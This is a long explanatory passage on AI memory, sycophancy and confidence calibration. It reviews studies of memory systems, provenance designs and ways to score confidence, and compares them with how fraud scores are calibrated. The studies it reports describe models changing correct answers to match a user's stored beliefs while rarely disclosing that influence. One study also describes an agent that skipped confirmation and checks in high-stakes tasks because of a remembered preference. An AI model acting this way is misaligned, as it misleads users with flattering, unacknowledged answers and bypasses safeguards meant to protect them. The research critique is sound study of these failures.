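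Two papers from Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, measure this effect. The first, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on financial questions accompanied by invented information about the user's beliefs and preferences, written to conflict with the correct answer. On FinanceBench, a test of questions about company reports, this information reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 87% to 49% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Both models scored 83% when given neutral information instead, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

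The researchers also recorded how often a model's response disclosed that the preference had affected the answer. On FinanceBench, the rate ranged from 23% to 49%. They then tested models on FinanceAgent, where they have to look up documents themselves, and supplied the preferences as the result of a memory lookup, as a real assistant might receive them. GPT-5.2's responses disclosed the preferences' influence in only 2% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's in none.

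Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) summarizes this by saying that most models left over 90% of their errors unacknowledged. In the paper, that is true of four of the eight models. The measure also counts errors that the preference didn't cause. Opus 4.5 got 46% of the FinanceAgent questions wrong with the preferences present and 35% wrong without them, so in many cases there may have been nothing to acknowledge. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on FinanceBench with preferences is 62% in one place and 45% in another. But the drops in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on FinanceBench are consistent and too large for these problems to explain.

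The second paper, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), looks at preferences and beliefs that a system has stored by itself. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, fed each one to Mem0, MemOS or Zep, which are memory systems, and then asked a model a related question with the retrieved memories in its context. In one example, a user insists that 115 degrees is the normal maximum for bending a knee. The system stores "User thinks 115° is the maximum range for knee flexion", and the model later picks 0–115 degrees as the normal range instead of the correct 0–135.

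The memory in this example accurately records what the user thought, and a link to the original chat would confirm that. But the model mistakenly treated the user's opinion as evidence about knees.

Bensal and colleagues measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the misconception suggested. They compared the memory systems with a baseline in which the model saw the full conversation. These are the results for moral questions, where the simulated user had argued for a principle that would justify the wrong choice:

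| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions. GPT-5.2 switched in 4.9% of cases with the full conversation and in 6.4% to 7.8% with the memory systems. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's detailed results for GPT-5.2 show more switches to the suggested wrong answer than switches away from the right one. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, since every switch to the suggested wrong answer is also a switch away from the right one. The results for moral questions don't have this problem.

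The researchers blame the extraction step. Mem0 and MemOS draw mainly on the user's messages, so they can keep the misconception and lose the assistant's correction. When the researchers made Mem0 treat the assistant's messages as content worth keeping, GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the extracted memories with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. Both changes also slightly improved accuracy on a version of the LoCoMo memory test. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5% and slightly reduced accuracy on that test.

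Zep, which makes the system with the lowest rates on moral questions, disputes the paper's conclusion. In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, Zep objects that the test prompt told models to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories", while the baseline had no such instruction. A model that obeys will repeat any misconception in the memories. Zep also objects that the test replaced the conversation with memories, whereas real products use both together.

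The paper's data partly support the first objection. With the prompt used for memories, the rate on moral questions was 31.2% when the model had extracted memories and 21.4% when it had the full conversation instead. With a minimal prompt, the rates were 27.7% and 12.6%. So the memory prompt raises the rate, but even with the minimal prompt, the rate is more than twice as high with extracted memories as with the full conversation. The second objection stands because Bensal and colleagues didn't test memories alongside a live conversation.

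Some independent evidence comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025), which tested models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative responses, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied in size with the model and the type of context.

It isn't always clear whether a memory's influence on an answer is a mistake. A workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* found that creative answers matched a stored preference 87–91% of the time with memory systems, compared with 47–55% with the full conversation. The paper calls those preferences irrelevant, but Zep replies that this measure penalizes an assistant for suggesting the user's favorite dystopian novel when he asks for a dystopian novel. Whether that suggestion is a failure depends on whether he wanted something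 new, but either way a source display should show him that his stored preference affected it.

A saved preference can cause an assistant to leave something out of an answer, and an omission has no text for a citation to attach to. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests for such omissions by giving an assistant the same question and saved facts and changing only its assumptions about the user, such as adding a preference for short, simple answers. The test counts answers that leave out a critical item without telling the user. In some versions the user states the preference, and in others the model infers it from an unrelated chat. A reader of the shortened answer can't see what is missing, even if every remaining sentence has a citation. Only a list of sources for the whole answer, including the instructions and preferences that affected its form, could alert the reader.

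A memory can also affect actions. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six models' behavior with and without memory, which amounts to a removal test on the memory as a whole. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, it also skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. The user had made the request, but for a different kind of task. An entry that stores "prefers not to confirm" without the task would have a valid source and still mislead the agent.

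### Agent Zero Memory: citations from storage to answer

A system can't reliably show sources it didn't keep when it stored the information. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a design in which every stored item has an origin label, a creation time that the system can't change, and a pointer to its evidence. The five labels are SCAN, DOC, DIALOGUE, MANUAL and INFER, which marks inferences. The pointer leads back to the original message or file, sometimes through summaries.

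The system organizes this material as a timeline of events and changes, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a set of curated documents that hold lasting facts such as preferences. When a question requires memory, the system searches all three at once. Each search can open the original material before producing a partial answer with citations and a confidence score. The system then merges the partial answers into one, with a combined list of citations and a single confidence score.

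Zhu and Wu call the central rule a *citation lock*. An answer may cite only items the system opened while answering, and every claim needs support from a cited item. If the system can't meet both conditions, it must decline to answer. Zhu and Wu say this makes fabrication structurally impossible.

The software enforces only the first condition. It prevents the model from citing an item it hasn't opened, which guarantees that the source exists. The model can still misunderstand an email and cite it for a claim the email doesn't support. The restriction also doesn't show that a source influenced the answer, because the model could open a document after settling on what to say.

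Inferences can also satisfy the lock, because the cited items may be memories that the system has derived. For example, "You like heavy metal" could cite an opened entry that reads "Likes heavy metal". The entry supports the claim word for word, but the entry is wrong. To catch this, the system would have to follow the evidence pointer to the receipt and check whether the receipt supports the claim. The INFER label at least shows which entries need this check.

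The system answered 95.60% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, and 93.60% on LoCoMo. The best previously reported scores were 94.87% and 92.50%. The lead on LongMemEval is about four of 500 questions in a single run, which is smaller than the score's standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The earlier scores come from other groups' tests, which may have used different prompts and judges. The results show that a system can keep detailed provenance and still score as well as the best alternatives, but the tests graded only the answers, not the citations.

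The design calls for calibrated belief, but Zhu and Wu list calibration as future work. A user can trace an answer to the email behind it, but can't yet rely on the confidence score beside it.

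## Producing a confidence figure for each claim

The confidence scores in Agent Zero Memory and PreCoMem are not tested probabilities. A developer who wants a better figure has four main options: read it from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to state it, generate the answer several times and measure how much the answers agree, or train a separate, smaller model on features of the evidence.

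### Four ways to get a figure

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an assistant is filling in the user's home city on a form, and the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.97. The developer can use 0.97 as the confidence figure without any extra computation. But *CALIBER* notes that this is the probability of the next token, not the probability that the answer is correct. The model may give "Leeds" a high probability only because an old email in its context window contains the word.

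Token probabilities may also be unavailable, because a developer who uses a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on a company's servers) gets them only if the company returns them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) link the rise of API access to a shift in research toward verbalized confidence, where the model writes a confidence number with its answer.

Verbalized confidence takes a few extra tokens and works with any API, but the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang asked six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right. The numbers are more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

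Changing the confidence scale helps a little. All the models' confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, after allowing for how well the models did on the task. But when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the figures still clustered near the top. That suggests the models tend to give certain numbers, whatever those numbers mean on the scale.

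Measuring agreement means generating the answer several times, with some randomness, and counting how many answers match the most common one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on three open models and 17 tasks. They also combined it with verbalized confidence:

combined score = ½ × share of answers that agree + ½ × average stated confidence of those answers

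If two attempts both give "Leeds", with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the models and the tasks in each area.

| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
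| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The combined score from two attempts beat either signal alone from eight. This saves substantial computation, because a reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and each attempt takes as much computation as the first. The scores are only good for ranking, though. Del and colleagues chose AUROC, which measures ranking, because neither signal is on a reliable probability scale.

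Agreement between attempts can be misleading for personal claims because every attempt uses the same evidence. Ten attempts based on the same concert receipt may all conclude that the user likes heavy metal. Also repeating the search with differently worded queries would at least expose claims that depend on which emails the search happened to return. Del and colleagues also used questions with multiple-choice or numerical answers, which are easy to compare, whereas claims written as sentences require another model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

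A separate model can estimate confidence from the evidence itself, using features such as its age, its source, the number of supporting records and any contradictions. A simple version is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. For a claim about where someone lives, it might look like this:

s = 0.5 + 2.0 × (user said so) − 0.4 × (years since then) + 0.7 × (other sources) − 2.5 × (contradictions)

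confidence = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the user said three years ago that he lives in Leeds, and a delivery email supports it. Then s = 0.5 + 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 2.0, and the confidence is 88%. If the assistant then finds a bill sent to him at an address in Bristol, s falls to −0.5 and the confidence falls to 38%.

These weights are invented. A developer would fit them to claims that users had confirmed or rejected, and the main difficulty is getting enough of those. The corrections are also a biased sample, because users tend to correct only the errors they notice. Another common problem is counting related records as independent evidence. Three hundred golf photos would count as three hundred supporting records unless the developer grouped them.

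| Method | Extra cost | Typical failure | Available through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | High probability for a wrong answer that the context makes likely | Only if the provider returns them |
| Verbalized confidence | A few tokens | Numbers bunch near the top | Yes |
| Agreement | A full answer for each attempt | All attempts make the same mistake | Yes |
| Separate model | Little to run, but needs confirmed and rejected claims | Counts related records as independent | Yes, since it runs on the developer's own records |

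A developer can combine these methods by using the stated confidence and the agreement between two attempts as inputs to the separate model, which then learns from outcomes how much weight to give each.

### Why stated confidence bunches near the top

A model may hold much more information about which of its answers are doubtful than its stated confidence shows. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found evidence of this in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of the questions but got only 57.2% right, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, little better than chance. A measure based on the probabilities of the first token reached 0.701, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, reached 0.837 at best.

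*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores to a small group of internal components that behave much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Adjusting only the top ten components greatly improved calibration, but stronger adjustments began to disrupt other useful computation. The paper suggests that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may strengthen the bias, and it cites earlier findings that training on human preferences can worsen overconfidence. Its own results can't show whether this is true, because all the models it studied had been through post-training.

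Asking a model for a numerical confidence score seems to make it more overconfident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a numerical score.

### What training changes

Developers who can change the model can train it to state better confidence figures. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can include a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and outcome. As Wang and colleagues explain, this method can only reward figures that the model generates during training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below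 50%.

They derive how strongly training pushes the model toward a given number:

push = how often the model states the number × (expected reward for that number − average reward)

Suppose a type of answer is right 30% of the time, but the model almost always assigns it 95% confidence and outputs 30% only once in a thousand responses. Outputting 30% instead of 95% would raise the expected reward by (0.95 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.42. But because the model so rarely outputs 30%, the average training signal toward it is only about 0.001 × 0.42, so the correct figure remains rare.

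Before reinforcement learning, CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence figures. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each mathematics problem and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If 20 were right, the target was 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one. The model then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value.

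Adding CalibSFT to training with one standard reward reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other benchmarks. The original model's ECE was 0.344 and 0.469, respectively. Adding CalibSFT also raised AUROC, from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 elsewhere. These averages qualify the earlier finding that calibration training alone left AUROC flat, because the model trained without CalibSFT scored 0.82 on the mathematics benchmarks, against 0.72 for the original model.

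*CALIBER* trains a model to give two confidence figures. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and after answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the first figure should be 60% every time, while the second should be high for the six right answers and low for the four wrong ones. In a personal assistant, the first figure would estimate, before the search, whether the assistant can answer this sort of question about the user, and the second would take into account the email it found.

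For a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), this reduced ECE in mathematics to 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained a single figure. The researchers used the same questions to choose which version of each model to report, so both figures may be somewhat too low. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model got only 5% right and had an ECE of 0.296, an average gap of about 30 points between confidence and accuracy. This was still the lowest ECE of the 7-billion-parameter models tested.

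Cacioli tried to train Gemma to state in one attempt how often it would be right in ten. He generated ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, converted the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%, and trained the model on those targets. His preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right. That left almost no examples with low confidence targets, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

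When he put the other questions back, which wasn't part of the plan, AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

Cacioli compares this AUROC with 0.999 for the ten attempts themselves, but no assistant could achieve that figure in use, because he counted how many of the ten answers were *right*, which requires the answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores zero on his measure, even though its answers agree perfectly.

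CalibSFT, *CALIBER* and Cacioli's method all need answer keys for training, and most claims about users have none. After training with CalibSFT or *CALIBER*, calibration error was also generally larger on unfamiliar material, such as a new user's mailbox would be, than on mathematics. So even a model with this training needs its figures checked against outcomes, and perhaps recalibrated as fraud scores are, before they can serve as probabilities for personal claims.

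### General User Models: scoring claims from what a user does

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores claims about a person directly. The system, developed by researchers at Stanford University, Microsoft Research and elsewhere, is called a General User Model (GUM). It watches what someone does on a computer and builds a collection of statements about that person, called *propositions*, each with a confidence score.

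The raw material is observations such as screenshots, notifications and emails, each stored with its source and time. One model turns screenshots into text, and a filter is meant to block anything the user wouldn't want recorded. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, explains what the observation shows and then writes a proposition. For someone who switches between a paper draft and a cooking video, the proposition might be "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing".

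The same model then gives the proposition a support score from 1 to 10, which the system converts to a confidence between 0 and 1. The model's instructions are to score conservatively, since the user may have only glanced at an application on the screen, and to reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence. In the paper's example, an invitation is on the screen, and the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to "User is invited to friend's wedding" and 0.4 to "User needs to buy or rent a suit". The system also stores links from each proposition to the observations that support it.

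When new observations arrive, the system looks up similar propositions and has the model revise them. In one example, the ice cream proposition and a new one, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each have a score of 6. The revised version, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", has a score of 10. Two observations were enough to broaden the claim and raise its score to the maximum. Revision can also lower a score. The system keeps propositions that fall to zero but doesn't normally return them in searches.

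Each proposition also has a decay factor, which the model chooses according to how quickly the proposition is likely to become outdated. When the system searches its propositions, it multiplies each one's relevance by

e^(−2 × decay factor × age in days)

A larger factor therefore makes a proposition fade faster. But the paper's example gives a factor of 1.0 to being a Ph.D. student, which it describes as slow to decay, and 0.6 to debugging a memory leak, which it calls transient. Under the formula, the student claim would keep 14% of its relevance after a day and the debugging claim 30%, the reverse of what those descriptions imply. The decay factor affects only the search, so unless a new observation triggers a revision, "User is debugging a memory leak" still has the same confidence a year later.

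### Are General User Models well calibrated?

Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on email with 18 people, mostly from their own institution. Each person supplied their last 200 emails and judged whether 30 propositions were true, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. One reduced version could revise propositions but, without search, had access only to recent ones. The other had neither search nor revision and gave no confidence scores. Participants also compared the versions' output in pairs.

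In a second study, five people ran an assistant built on the system for five days. It watched their screens without making suggestions on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. The last column of the table shows the approximate Brier score each version would have received if it had given every proposition the same confidence, equal to that version's overall accuracy.

| Study and version | Accuracy | Share of comparisons won | Brier score | Brier score for a constant |
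|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, full system | 76.15% | 61.8% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Email, no search | 73.28% | 46.3% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Email, no search or revision | 74.41% | 42.0% | No scores given | – |
| Five days, full system | 79% | Not compared | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Search and revision did not improve the propositions' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they did make people prefer the output. Search also greatly improved the confidence scores.

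The full system's Brier scores don't support the paper's claim that it was well calibrated in both studies. In the email study, its score of 0.17 is barely better than the constant's 0.18, and the difference is within the 0.03 margin of error. In the five-day study, its score of 0.28 is much worse than the constant's. It is also worse than giving every proposition 50%, which always scores 0.25, and about the same as giving every proposition 45%.

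Shaikh and colleagues report that most of the error comes from underconfidence, which they prefer because an overconfident assistant might wrongly assume it knows what the user wants. That preference is reasonable for a product, but the underconfidence follows from a prompt that calls for conservative scores. Claims scored at 40% that are right 75% of the time are as badly calibrated as claims scored at 75% that are right 40% of the time. The prompt also defines the score by how much evidence there is, which isn't the same as how likely the claim is to be true.

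Every proposition with the top score in the email study was right, but the full system had only 180 propositions. If they were spread evenly over the ten scores, 18 had the top one, and 18 right out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 85%. The paper also reports that a handful of propositions with high confidence scores were wrong.

The accuracy figures may not cover every proposition, because the researchers told participants to skip any that violated their privacy preferences. Participants flagged seven from the full system. One person who flagged three complained that a proposition based on a phishing email had "decently high" confidence and was completely wrong. If that person skipped it, the accuracy figures leave out a confident error, which a test of calibration should catch.

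Participants were well placed to judge claims about themselves, but many of the propositions were easy to agree with. Participants marked as correct, for example, that someone values their privacy and that someone is aware of the risks of investing, which are true of most people. Other propositions were hedged, such as "is likely a frequent traveler" or "may be experiencing stress". A user can accept "may be experiencing stress" without being stressed, so it is unclear what a confidence score for that sentence measures. The survey also asked about propositions "with high confidence", so participants evidently saw the scores at some point. If they saw them while judging, the scores may have influenced their answers.

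The five people in the second study were acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, which may have made them more generous. The models are also old now, and newer ones might do better. The studies show that a system can make mostly accurate claims about a person from their email or screen, but not that its confidence figures are more useful than the average accuracy.

### What a record shows and whether it is still true

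An assistant can be certain that an email contains a Leeds address and still be unsure that the user lives there. A figure for "User lives in Leeds" has to cover at least three questions: whether the system read the email correctly, whether the address was right when the sender wrote it, and whether it is still right. The chance that the claim is true today is roughly

P(read correctly) × P(true then, if read correctly) × P(still true, if true then)

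Suppose the first two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, the email is three years old, and people like this user have a 10% chance of moving each year. The chance that he hasn't moved is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the confidence in the claim is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.73 ≈ 0.70. An assistant that reported 99% would be giving its confidence in its reading of the email as its confidence in the claim.

The last factor, the chance that a claim is still true, depends on the type of claim. A date of birth doesn't change. A hotel booking expires on a known date, though the user may cancel before then. Jobs, addresses and relationships can change at any time, so the chance that a claim about them is still true falls gradually. A single decay rate for all claims would be wrong for most of them.

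The absence of new evidence can also change the figure. Suppose 80% of moves leave some trace in a mailbox, such as a message about a new electricity account, and the assistant has searched three years of mail without finding one. Before the search, the chance that the user had stayed was 73%, and the chance that he had moved without leaving a trace was 27% × 20% ≈ 5%. So the chance that he is still there is now 0.73/(0.73 + 0.05), or about 93%, and the overall figure rises from 70% to about 89%. This works only if the assistant can see the mailbox where the trace would appear. If he changed email providers two years ago, finding no trace in the old mailbox is much weaker evidence that he stayed.

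A memory entry that holds a dated statement should therefore also hold the confidence that the system understood the source correctly, not the final 89%. The final figure would become outdated, and nobody could tell how much of the doubt came from the email and how much from the passage of time.

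## How fraud scores are calibrated, and what carries over

Developers of personal assistants have few checked claims to use in correcting a confidence figure, whereas payment companies can compare a very large number of fraud scores with outcomes. These companies score card payments for fraud before accepting them, and over the following weeks cardholders report many of the frauds that got through.

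### From a purchase to a dispute

Suppose a thief buys a stolen card number for $10 and uses it to order a television online. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat describes what usually happens next. The thief resells the television, the cardholder eventually notices the payment on a statement and disputes it, and the shop's payment processor takes the money back from the shop.

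The time to stop a fraudulent payment is at checkout. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides what to do in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. The characteristics include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card and how many payments on the card have failed in the past day.

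Radar's model turns these characteristics into a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives three sample payments. Radar blocks the one that scores 92, sends the one that scores 68 to a person for review, and accepts the one that scores 23. On a plan without the review feature, Radar would also accept the payment that scores 68.

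The label comes later and depends on whether the cardholder disputes the payment. Manapat says a dispute can take a week, two weeks or two months to arrive. In his example, a model built on 31 December uses no payments from November or December, because an undisputed payment from mid-December may still be a fraud that nobody has noticed.

Disputes and fraud are also slightly different events. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes separate scores for the chance of a dispute, of an early warning from the card issuer, and of fraud, reported or not. Some issuers settle fraud internally and never tell the card network, so a model trained only on disputes would underestimate fraud. A confidence model trained on users' corrections has the same problem, because it estimates whether the user will correct a claim rather than whether the claim is wrong.

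### Is a score of 75 a 75% chance of fraud?

Stripe describes its older risk score, which has thresholds at 65 and 75, as "the probability" of a fraudulent dispute or early warning. Several things suggest that users shouldn't take this literally.

Radar's score is probably not a percentage chance of fraud. Stripe puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. If the score were a percentage, the sample payment, which scores 23, would be about 230 times as likely as average to be fraudulent, yet Stripe labels it normal. By default, Radar also accepts payments that score between 65 and 74. If about 70% of those were fraudulent, accepting them would make sense only for a shop that loses more than twice as much by turning away a genuine customer as by accepting a fraudulent payment.

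Stripe's overall figures suggest the same thing. Stripe says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, that is about 1,000 wrong blocks and 1,000 frauds, so even if Radar caught every fraud, only about half of its blocks would be right. If it blocked only payments with at least a 75% chance of fraud, at least 75% of its blocks should be right. This isn't proof, because the figures are rough and Stripe doesn't say whether its fraud rate includes frauds that Radar blocked.

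A shop can still use the score to rank payments and choose a cutoff. To find out what a score means, the shop has to check how often its past payments with that score were fraudulent. Stripe recommends this kind of backtest for a similar score it gives to companies that issue cards. It notes that a score above 20 might mean particularly high risk for one company, even where Stripe labels it "normal".

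### Why rare events need good scores

A widely used public dataset contains 284,807 card payments by European cardholders, of which 492, or 0.17%, are fraudulent. A program that labeled every payment genuine would be right 99.8% of the time but catch no fraud.

In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) trained a simple detector on part of this dataset. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of genuine payments, it caught 83% of the frauds. At those rates, it would catch about 408 frauds and flag about 284 genuine payments across the whole dataset, so 59% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent. On a test set that was half fraud, 99.9% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent.

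With a slightly less selective threshold, the detector might flag 1% of genuine payments, or about 2,843. Even if it also caught all 492 frauds, only 15% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent.

### Correcting scores after training on balanced data

Rare events also make training harder. Some models tend to neglect the rare class, and complex models take a long time to fit on very large datasets (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*). A common remedy for both problems is undersampling, which keeps every fraud but only a random share of the genuine payments. On the public dataset, keeping 492 of the 284,315 genuine payments gives a training set that is half fraud. The share kept, β, is about 0.00173.

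The model then learns from data in which fraud is far more common than it really is, so its scores are too high. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, give the relationship between the true probability *p* and the inflated score *q*:

q = p / (p + β(1 − p))

This is easier to follow in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Discarding most of the genuine payments divides their number by 1/β, or about 578, and leaves the frauds alone. The odds of fraud therefore rise by a factor of 578 for every payment:

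q/(1 − q) = (1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = βq / (βq − q + 1)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 0.00173 gives about 0.0156, which is a probability of about 1.5%.

| Score from the balanced model | Corrected probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17% |
| 0.90 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 63% |

The first row is a useful check on the correction. A score of 0.50 means the payment's characteristics are equally common in fraudulent and genuine payments, so its corrected probability is the base rate.

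Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) note in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* that the bias from undersampling does not change the ranking of payments but significantly damages calibration. A team that measured only AUROC would not notice that its scores were inflated.

### When to block a payment

Whether the inflation matters depends on what happens to the score next. Suppose a missed fraud costs a shop £100, and wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs it £5 in lost profit and goodwill. Accepting a payment with probability *p* of fraud costs 100p on average, and blocking it costs 5(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when

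100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/105 ≈ 4.8%

More generally, the threshold is the cost of blocking a genuine payment divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of missing a fraud. It is well below 50% here because missing a fraud is twenty times as expensive as blocking a genuine payment.

The uncorrected score of 0.90 is far above this threshold, so a shop that took it literally would block the payment. At the corrected probability of 1.5%, accepting the payment costs £1.53 on average and blocking it costs £4.92, so the shop should accept it. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* argues that decisions based on costs need scores that both separate fraud from genuine payments and estimate the real probability of fraud.

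The shop could also keep the inflated scores and move the threshold. A true probability of 4.8% corresponds to an inflated score of about 0.967, so blocking above that score gives the same decisions. But the shop can't apply a threshold meant for probabilities to inflated scores.

The threshold should also change with the amount at stake. If missing the fraud would cost £400 and a wrong block still costs £5, the threshold falls to 1.2%, and the shop should block the same payment.

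### Recalibrating against outcomes

Dal Pozzolo's formula removes only the distortion that undersampling causes. If the model is overconfident for some other reason, the corrected figures will still be wrong. Fixing that requires a set of payments that the model hasn't trained on, with known outcomes and the real proportion of fraud.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve to these cases, using the score *s* to predict the outcome:

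log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × s

It has only two numbers to estimate, *a* and *b*, so it can work with relatively little data. But it will fit badly if the true relationship has a different shape.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of fraud. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups whose fraud rates are in the wrong order. If four equally large groups, from lowest score to highest, had fraud rates of 2%, 5%, 4% and 20%, it would merge the middle two and assign each a probability of 4.5%. The method can fit a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data.

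Phelps and colleagues show that ordinary Platt scaling can't properly fix undersampling when the model is otherwise perfect. Taking logarithms of the odds equation above gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log β + log(q/(1 − q))

This is a straight line if the input is the log odds of *q*, but Platt scaling normally uses *q* itself. Using the log odds instead solves the problem, because the method then only has to fit an intercept of log β and a slope of 1. Ordinary Platt scaling works for a model whose scores are pulled toward 50% in a particular S-shaped pattern.

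They tested this in simulations where they knew the true probability of every case. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared), in percentage points, after recalibrating on a million cases for an event with an average probability of 0.22%. The flexible version replaces the straight line with a smooth curve.

| The model's own error | Correction formula | Platt scaling | Platt on log odds | Flexible Platt on log odds | Isotonic regression |
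|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Scores too close to 50% | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Scores too close to 0 or 100% | 0.881 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| Random noise | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.069 |

The formula is exact for a perfect model, but for a model whose scores are too extreme, its typical error is four times the average probability. This matters for assistants because language models' stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. Phelps and colleagues recommend the flexible version unless there is reason to think ordinary Platt scaling would have suited the model if the data had not been undersampled.

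Isotonic regression has the same error in the first three rows because it uses only the order of the scores, which those distortions don't change. With 100,000 cases instead of a million, its error doubled to 0.082. The smaller set contains only about 220 of the rare events, which provide most of the information.

The Brier score barely reflects these differences. In the first row it was 0.00213 for every method, because almost all cases are non-events that each method scores close to zero. A developer trying to detect a rare type of error should therefore compare stated and observed rates among the high scores.

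### Anchoring scores to false alarms

Security teams retrain their models often to keep up with new attacks, and each new model may use a different range of scores. A rule such as "block above 0.8" can then start blocking far more or far fewer cases. To address this, Berlin, who works at Cisco, converts each score to a fixed scale based on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that score at least that high. On this scale, 0.30 always means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.50 means 0.1% and 0.70 means 0.01%.

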